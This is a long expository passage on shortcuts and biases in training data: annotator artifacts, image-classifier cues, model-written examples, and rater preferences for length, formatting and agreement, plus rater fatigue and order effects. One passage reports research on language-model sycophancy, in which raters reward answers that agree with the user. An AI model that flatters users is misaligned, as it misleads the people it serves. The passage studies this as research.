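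Geva and colleagues first tested whether adding the writer's identity to each example helped a model choose the right answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. They then trained a model to identify from the text alone which of the five most productive workers, if any, had written an example. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.8 for the main question writer in OpenBookQA and between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 in MultiNLI. So a model can often identify who wrote a question from its text, much as the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues learned to recognize which language model had written an answer.

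The most important test used examples from writers the model had never seen. Developers normally split a dataset at random, so the same people's work appears in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues instead held out groups of five less productive workers and trained on everyone else. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size, for all five groups they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

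To check whether these workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of the held-out worker's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest soon rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. It barely changed on MultiNLI, which is much larger and depends less on a few writers. The gains may come partly from shared subjects as well as style, since one person's questions may cover similar topics. Either way, a random split overestimates how well a model will handle questions from new people. Geva and colleagues recommend that no writer contribute to both the training and the test set.

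### Habits that begin in the instructions

Some habits that workers share come from the instructions they were given. The SNLI instructions included one worked example, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The suggested true sentence (entailment) was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one described puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one described pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for entailment, and purposes like catching a stick became typical of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example gave workers these ideas.

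In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 14 other datasets, mostly of questions and answers. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples in the workers' instructions and counted how often it appeared in what the workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected data. In Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, 36% of the instruction examples and 59% of the workers' questions asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name".

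A common pattern might reflect only the task, since questions about duration naturally begin with "How long". To test whether the examples shown to workers also contributed, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples. The pattern became substantially less frequent, which is good evidence that the examples had caused part of it.

A repeated question form mainly narrows the range of the training data, and the test data share that range. It isn't necessarily a cue, because it may not help predict the answer. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models did worse on questions that didn't. On the six datasets where they tested two sizes of the same model, the gap averaged about nine points for the smaller version and four for the larger. With all the training data, the gaps shrank to about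 five and one and a half points. The SNLI example probably did more harm, because it showed workers a different way of writing for each label.

### Habits of photographers and doctors

Besides the subject, a photographer chooses the angle, the background and any mark added afterwards, much as a writer chooses phrasing. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one such mark, a tag naming the picture's source. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.) The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. The organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, and nobody noticed the tags for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

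Lapuschkin and colleagues divided a model's output score among the pixels of an image to map the areas that contributed most. For an older type of classifier, the map highlighted the tag in the lower left corner instead of the horse. To confirm this, they cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse". They then pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

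A deep neural network trained on the same images barely reacted when the researchers removed the tag, so here too the presence of a cue did not guarantee that a model would use it. But the network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, because people usually photograph aeroplanes against the sky, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the maps by eye and found it only with a program that grouped similar maps.

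Doctors' habits can produce cues too. A dermatologist may lay a ruler beside a suspicious skin lesion, or mark it with ink, but not do this for an ordinary mole. A ruler in the photograph would then predict cancer. This link, unlike the source tag's, has a sound medical basis, because the ruler reflects an expert's suspicion. But a model that relies on the ruler only repeats the doctor's judgement. It could miss a melanoma in a patient's own phone picture with no ruler, or raise a false alarm about a harmless mole that somebody happened to measure. A developer can check for this as with the Ferrari, by adding a ruler to some pictures and cropping it out of others.

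Viewpoint and background are harder to cut out. People rarely photograph a television from behind, as *Objaverse* (2022) points out, so a training set of ordinary photographs contains few images of the back of one. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built a test set called *ObjectNet* to measure the effect. They asked crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions for how to turn each object, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the collection used to train most image classifiers of the time. On those shared categories, classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

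Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that much of this drop had another cause. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room, so a classifier may name the wrong object. Borji drew a box around the intended object in 18,574 images and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. They were 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate than on the full pictures. One recognised 70% of bananas in the boxes but only 27% in the full scenes. Even on generous assumptions, accuracy was still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

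The objection mostly changes the explanation of the drop, which is still relevant to habits because photographers also habitually place one object in the middle of the frame. *Objaverse* isolates the effect of viewpoint more cleanly. It tested classifiers on three-dimensional models of objects, rendered from random angles on a plain, uniform background, and accuracy still fell sharply for unusual orientations. These figures describe image classifiers of their time, and models trained on larger and more varied collections may handle odd angles better.

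### Examples written by models, or with their help

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the features that best identified SNLI contradictions for a hypothesis-only model. The study tried a training method that gives less weight to examples that such a model classifies easily. This reduced the full model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, a modest change for a method meant to remove the cues' influence.

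Developers increasingly have language models write examples instead, which can make the cues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. The partial-input test reached 72% on the hypotheses written by people. It reached 86% on those by Mistral 7b, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 96% on those by GPT-4, according to an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024).

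GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. The phrase is a good choice for any single caption, since hardly anyone in the photos is swimming, but repeated this often, it reveals the label. The models also copied from the instructions, as human workers had. The word "Someone" appears in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence, and Llama 2 used it 4,092 times, always in neutral sentences.

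GPT-4's data would have passed an ordinary quality check. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% for the human data. Yet its labels were the easiest to guess without the caption, probably because GPT-4, like an AI judge, repeats the same habits throughout, while the 2,500 workers had many different ones. Some of its habits also resemble those of people. GPT-4 had not copied the human wording, but a hypothesis-only model trained on the human sentences predicted 88% of GPT-4's labels correctly, compared with 72% for other human sentences.

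The three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the models' output unfiltered. Newer models may produce less repetitive text, and many developers filter the generated text or vary the prompts. The partial-input test can show whether those measures worked, but only for cues in the part of the input being tested.

Data from human workers may also contain a language model's habits. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on a summarisation task had probably used a language model. The estimate covers only that task and is based on inferences about who had used one. If many workers use the same assistant, their writing will share the phrases it produces most often. Geva and colleagues' safeguard of testing on new writers would then fail to reveal the problem, because the new writers would have the same habits as the old ones.

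## Rater preferences for length, formatting and agreement

Unlike writers, whose habits show in the wording of a dataset, raters leave theirs in the labels, because they choose between answers that someone else, usually a language model, has written. Researchers most often report that raters favour longer answers, answers with headings and lists, and answers that agree with the user.

### Why a rater might choose the longer answer

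A rater can see at a glance which answer is longer, but has to read both to find out whether the extra paragraphs help. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and one answer gives a single method while the other gives six under bold headings. The second looks more thorough, and the headings make it quick to scan. The rater can easily see what the short answer leaves out by comparing it with the long one. But if one of the six methods would ruin the fabric, the rater will notice only by knowing about fabrics or looking it up.

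Raters may therefore penalize omissions more than errors. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Raters may also pick the longer answer because their guidelines ask for complete answers. Agreement saves effort too, since a rater who shares the user's opinion has little reason to check an answer that endorses it.

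Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe this kind of judgement with the lens model from psychology, in which people use visible cues to infer qualities they cannot observe directly, such as accuracy. They reanalysed the scored conversations in PRISM and found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Both associations were weak, and the longer answers may really have been more informative.

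### Five features in altered pairs

A long answer usually differs from a short one in many ways besides length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The features studied were length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

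To make a pair, GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer. It then rewrote that version to weaken the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Rewriting tends to change an answer in unintended ways, such as smoothing its phrasing, but these changes should largely cancel when both versions are rewrites.

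Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from real users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. For agreement, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions were about research on language processing. They then ran four reward models on the same pairs.

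| Feature | People chose the answer with more of it | Reward models chose the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People rejected the longer version about two-thirds of the time, while the reward models mostly scored it higher. Both favored lists. Jargon had almost no effect on the reward models' scores, so their error was failing to penalize it as people did. Three general-purpose models, also tested as judges, chose the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

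People and reward models chose the agreeable answer in a pair about equally often, but they made opposite choices in 40.6% of these pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human labels. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that the three raters were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a majority, and on 19 of 85 agreement pairs. Three different raters might easily have reversed many of the split decisions, and no model can predict such chance differences. The averages are more reliable. The 33.7% has a standard error of about five points with 89 pairs, so the dislike of longer versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

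The length pairs did not isolate length perfectly either. In the paper's example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one that also mentioned cortisol and recommended at least 30 minutes a day. Raters who rejected such a version may have disliked its heavy wording more than its length.

### What the correlations mean

Bharadwaj and colleagues next looked for the source of the models' preferences in Skywork, the collection of preference pairs that all four reward models were trained on. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the structured answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The paper describes these as human choices, but Skywork merges several datasets, and models supplied some of the labels.

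The answer with more jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs but only a fifth of the altered ones. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expertise, whereas the rewriting added them where they weren't needed.

Across the altered pairs, the researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with the choice between them. The average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. If a feature is either present or absent and the order of the answers is balanced, the correlation is twice the share of pairs won by the answer with the feature, minus one. A correlation of −0.12 then corresponds to a share of 44%, and +0.36 to 68%.

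Both numbers come from altered pairs that differ in little except the feature. They do not show that people dislike long or structured answers in ordinary use, where those features may accompany better content. The human average also combines a liking for lists with a dislike of padding and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the two correlations, which have opposite signs.

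They conclude that training magnifies small patterns in the data, but the evidence for this is mixed. The preference for structured answers was 65.5% in the training sample and 89.5% in the models' choices between altered pairs. That looks like magnification, but people also chose the structured version about 90% of the time once the other differences were gone. The training data also doesn't clearly explain why the models prefer longer answers. Chosen answers in Skywork are shorter on average than rejected ones, and the correlation between length and preference in the sample was close to that of the people in the experiment. Further training on altered pairs did bring the reward models' rate of choosing the longer answer closer to people's.

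### Votes and existing datasets

When answers differ in ordinary ways, people tend to choose the longer one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length, headings, bold text and lists as separate variables to the Bradley-Terry model of the site's votes. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After they controlled for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

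Formatting had a large effect in a more recent analysis of Arena votes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, instead of deciding in advance which features to test. With length held constant, answers with more headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, so this figure applies to requests where raters have less to check.

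In PRISM, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the same increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points. But the median answer had only 57 words. At that length, an extra sentence may supply an explanation the user needs, so the result is weak evidence of whether people prefer 800 words to 400.

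These preferences vary greatly between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that clearly separated sections were among the best predictors of choices in HH-RLHF, while length and detail were among the best in a dataset built from Reddit. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. A developer who mixes these datasets gives the reward model contradictory examples.

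Raters prefer longer answers even when they listen to them and cannot skim, so skimming cannot fully explain the preference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 participants rated the same answers either as text or as audio. Longer answers got higher ratings in both forms. The effect was about 30% smaller in audio, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

The evidence on emojis is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, lists emojis, confident wording and length as possible influences on votes, and warns that some users may not read both answers. It does not measure these effects separately. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone to Arena's list of style features, but its analysis cannot rule out that cheerful answers are also better in other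 ways.

Evidence on agreement with the user is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 24 features. They found that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. But the estimated effects of explicit and implicit agreement were hard to separate, and they warned that the size of each effect may be unreliable.

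In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people had no clear preference for the agreeable version, possibly because they were reading answers to someone else's opinion. The raters in HH-RLHF had held the conversations themselves, and flattery probably influences people more when it is directed at them.

### Overused words

Raters may also favour particular words. Soon after chatbots became popular, readers noticed that the models overused "delve", "intricate" and similar terms. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after training on human preferences. Each version continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. The later version had also been trained to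 follow instructions and had received safety training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that raters were responsible.

Juzek and Ward then tested the preference directly. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more overused words.

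That 52.4% share is a very small lean, equivalent to about 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and it may be chance. The main significance test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split.

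The experiment also excluded "delve" and 20 other notorious words, because readers had begun to react against them. In an earlier study, Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, mainly because of the pairs featuring "delve". The version with more overused words won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs, so readers may have reacted against that word too.

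Neither study can show what raters thought of these words before the public associated them with AI. Raters may plausibly have helped to spread them, since optimisation can turn a slight bias in the reward into a strong tendency in the policy. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters' age or dialect might explain such a bias, or that people who skim unfamiliar text treat scholarly words as a sign of quality.

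### Whether a preference for length is a bias

A vote for the longer answer may mean that the rater mistook length for care, wanted more detail, or found something useful in the extra text. Developers who treat every such vote as bias will remove preferences and information they should have kept.

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the criteria most important for safety. Votes are therefore a poor guide to safety in such cases. The result does not prove that length caused the preference, because the longer answers may also have differed in tone or confidence.

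PRISM contains good evidence that some people really want longer answers. Chen and colleagues searched participants' comments on their conversations for explicit requests. At least 24% of participants asked for more detail at some point and 7% for something shorter, although the search missed most indirect requests and produced some false matches. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. If this estimate is extrapolated to someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation, the preference for length almost disappears. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if the preference were purely an error of judgement.

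Length can also be a by-product of useful content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges scored answers against a list of required points. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 across the judges, and answers that covered more of the required points were usually longer. But writers who averaged about 520 characters did no better overall than those who averaged about 230. These judges had a checklist, which raters of open-ended answers often lack, so the result doesn't show that human raters respond only to content.

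The balance also depends on the prompt. In PRISM, length had a greater effect on ratings when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, plausibly because a good answer needs more room in those cases. A paragraph of background might help someone weighing up a policy but annoy someone who asked when an event happened.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating these explanations. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that the researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the votes alone could not show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

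For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers kept the excellent document and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% when it was longer to 43.7% when it was shorter.

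If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the excellent document would win 57% of comparisons at equal length, and length would account for about two-thirds of its original lead. But a model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured a bias. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the lead that did not depend on length could be anywhere from 6% to 56%.

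A more decisive experiment would vary content and length separately. For each prompt, researchers would write one version with few useful points and one with many, each in a short and a long wording. Experts would confirm that both wordings contain the same points. Raters would choose once after a quick reading and again after checking every claim. If they preferred the longer wording of the same content only after the quick reading, they would have mistaken length for care. If they still preferred it after checking, they would like fuller wording for its own sake. If they preferred it neither time, the preference for length in ordinary data would come from the content that usually accompanies it. The result may differ between a medical question and a request for a story, so the experiment would need to cover many kinds of prompt.

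Existing results cover parts of this design. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw nearly the same content at two lengths and had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read carefully. They mostly chose the shorter version, which counts against a general preference for extra words. The lawyers, by contrast, spent a median of less than two minutes on each comparison, though the documents often differed by hundreds of words. They may have relied on length because they could not read everything, but nobody can tell without checking the content.

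### Reward models that penalise length

Reward models can depend on style more than people do. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected Arena votes in which the human voter chose one answer although style favoured the other. Five reward models agreed with the voter in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. This selection makes the test deliberately hard, but the votes also show that people often choose the less stylish answer when they have a reason to.

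Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made much longer and still be correct. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wordy correct answer (477) and an incorrect answer (184). A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the concise and wordy correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

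An older model based on the text classifier DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the wordy one. The developers of several recent models had selected training data to remove the preference for length. These models did worse on wordy correct answers than on concise ones, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

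Those extra words added nothing to the mathematics, so a mild penalty for them would be reasonable between otherwise equal answers. The penalty becomes a shortcut when it outweighs correctness. A developer who checks only whether a reward model still favours long answers would miss this failure, because a model that penalises length too heavily would pass.

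## Fatigue, order effects and time pressure in rating work

The lawyers who compared long documents in under two minutes may have judged by length because they could not read everything. Tiredness could have the same effect. A rater who checks every claim at the start of a session may only glance at the layout by the end. But many of tired raters' errors cancel out, so fatigue affects what a model learns only under certain conditions.

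### When tired raters create a shortcut

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Suppose also that attentive raters split evenly between them and tired raters always pick the longer one. If tired raters supply 20% of the labels, the longer answer wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

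If the tired raters clicked at random instead, the longer answer would win half the time and the gap would be zero. Random clicks would still make the scores separate good answers from bad ones less sharply, but they wouldn't favor any irrelevant feature. For example, if attentive raters choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, that corresponds to a score difference of 1. With 20% random labels, the share drops to 68% and the difference to 0.78.

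The assumption that tired raters always pick the longer answer is extreme. If they pick it 70% of the time, it wins 54% of all votes and the gap is only 0.16.

Tired raters who ignore the content altogether can also create a shortcut if they tend to see certain content when they are tired. For example, moderators might start clicking "harmless" late in the day to get through a queue that always ends with posts about football. The word "football" then predicts the label "harmless", even though no moderator has a view about football. If each moderator got the posts in a different random order, the careless clicks would be spread equally across all subjects.

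### Falling agreement in a long project

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The software recorded the time of every label. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, this means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

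The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, though it rose steadily for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But attentive students would produce runs too. The finished dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral tweets, which in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. A late batch with more tweets of one kind would therefore lengthen the runs even if the students were as careful as before.

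The students' labeling speed had no clear connection with how often they agreed. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, 0.80 both for gaps of a minute to an hour and for gaps of an hour to a day, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with longer gaps. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short window.

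Other explanations fit these figures at least as well. On average, the three labels for a tweet were less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last, so anything that got worse over the project would produce the same pattern. The later batches coincided with tests, deadlines and the end of the semester. The researchers think this is why the students spread out their work, but it may also have made them less careful.

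A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for tweets that often use irony. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute are probably going through the list together, and they may have discussed it, although they were supposed to label independently. That would explain why agreement dropped as soon as the gap exceeded a minute and then stayed level for gaps of up to a day. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate these explanations.

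Falling agreement is a poor warning sign for shortcuts. Random errors lower agreement, but a habit that tired raters share can raise it. In the worked example, two attentive raters agree on half of the equally good pairs, while two tired raters who always choose the longer answer agree on all of them. A company that checked only for disagreement would rank the tired raters above the attentive ones.

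### Screen design and position in the queue

Errors in one direction are more worrying than falling agreement, and experiments with hate-speech labels have found some. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs and collected labels for the same 3,000 tweets with every design.

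One group saw both questions on a single screen, where they could tick either label or choose "neither". They marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. A second group answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again for offensive language. They marked 33.5% as hate speech. A third group did the two passes in the opposite order and marked 59.0% as offensive.

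Kern and colleagues then trained a separate text classifier on the labels from each design and tested all five classifiers on the combined labels from all designs. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 77.2%. The others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The differences are small, but they show that a form's layout can affect the trained model. Because everyone who uses the form sees the same layout, they share the bias it introduces.

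In the two-pass designs, people labeled fewer tweets as offensive or hateful when the relevant question came second. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible reason the offensive-language labels from the second pass seemed lower in quality.

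Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalysed the same labels by position. Each person judged up to 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. None of the five designs showed a reliable rise. If the tweets were sorted by topic, a drift like this would make the later topics look slightly less hateful or offensive than the earlier ones to a classifier trained on the labels.

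Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators apply fewer labels as they go on because of fatigue or boredom, but people may also get used to crude language and become harder to offend. The two-pass designs do not settle which explanation is right. On the second pass, hate-speech labels became clearly rarer from the first tweet to the last, as expected if annotators were tiring, but offensive-language labels hardly changed.

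The size of the drift is also less certain than the published standard errors imply. Each tweet kept the same position for all 15 people who judged it, so a few milder tweets that happened to come late in their batches would look like an effect of position. The dataset has 44,550 labels but only 3,000 tweets, and the number of tweets limits how well anyone can rule this out.

### The influence of the previous item

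A rater's judgement can also depend on what came just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a worker's last label helped to predict the next one in several older datasets, after controlling for the correct answer.

In one task, workers read about two events and judged which had happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, the odds of giving a particular answer were about 43% lower if they had given the same answer to the previous question. They may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after black. In a task where workers scored translations, by contrast, a translation got a higher score if it followed a good one.

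Averaging scores across workers removed only part of the bias. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. With 15 workers the difference was still 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns the shared bias into random error.

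Among good workers, this effect was about three times as strong in the first third of the task as in the last third, presumably because they were still working out how to use the scale. It therefore does not seem to come from fatigue.

Preference pairs offer some protection against both kinds of drift. If a rater becomes stricter, or has just read an excellent answer, both scores in the next pair drop by about the same amount, and the difference between them barely changes. The protection fails if the change affects one answer more than the other. For example, a rater who grows impatient with detail will mark down only the longer answer.

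### Raters who contradict themselves

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *Moral Change or Noise?* that people simplify their decisions over time. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each. When the same pair came up again, people changed their choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

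Keswani and colleagues fitted a small model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how many of the eight features that person was using. About half of the participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, although the trend was modest. The researchers suggest that mental fatigue may have led people to look only at what mattered most to them, or that people may have worked out what they thought.

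The sessions took place on different occasions, sometimes days apart, so tiredness within a session cannot easily explain the change, though boredom with the task could. The participants who simplified were also the more consistent half, which could mean either that their opinions had settled or that they were bored and applying one simple rule. Every feature in this experiment was a fact about the patient that a thoughtful person might consider, whereas a rater who falls back on an answer's length is using something that may have no bearing on its quality.

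In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some ratings express any preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer someone gives without having an opinion. In PRISM, one participant scored the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a participant scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the participant had made up on the spot. They chose the cases for their inconsistency, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

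Ghafouri and colleagues' most important result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot. The researchers measured each person's consistency by comparing their scores for similar requests. The less consistent half of the raters were more permissive, scoring requests about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. Inconsistency therefore did not behave like random error, which would have left the average roughly unchanged.

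Part of this link may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the full 18.6%. The data do not show that the stricter raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve without the inconsistent raters.

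Inattention is another possible cause. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks, and that they depend on the wording and type of content. This is evidence against a few careless raters having produced them all, but it does not rule out tiredness, since a rater can pass an obvious check and still skim a difficult request.

### The rater-state hypothesis

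Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress, rather than tiredness alone, may change what raters reward. Raters who spend weeks on violent or disturbing material may come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once, validate the user's feelings without reservation and delay practical advice. They present this as a hypothesis and claim no direct evidence that it has happened.

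If a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises from p to p + f × δ. The worked example with tired raters used f = 0.2 and δ = 0.5. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a milder example, with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, which raises an even 50% chance to 53% and gives a reward gap of about 0.12.

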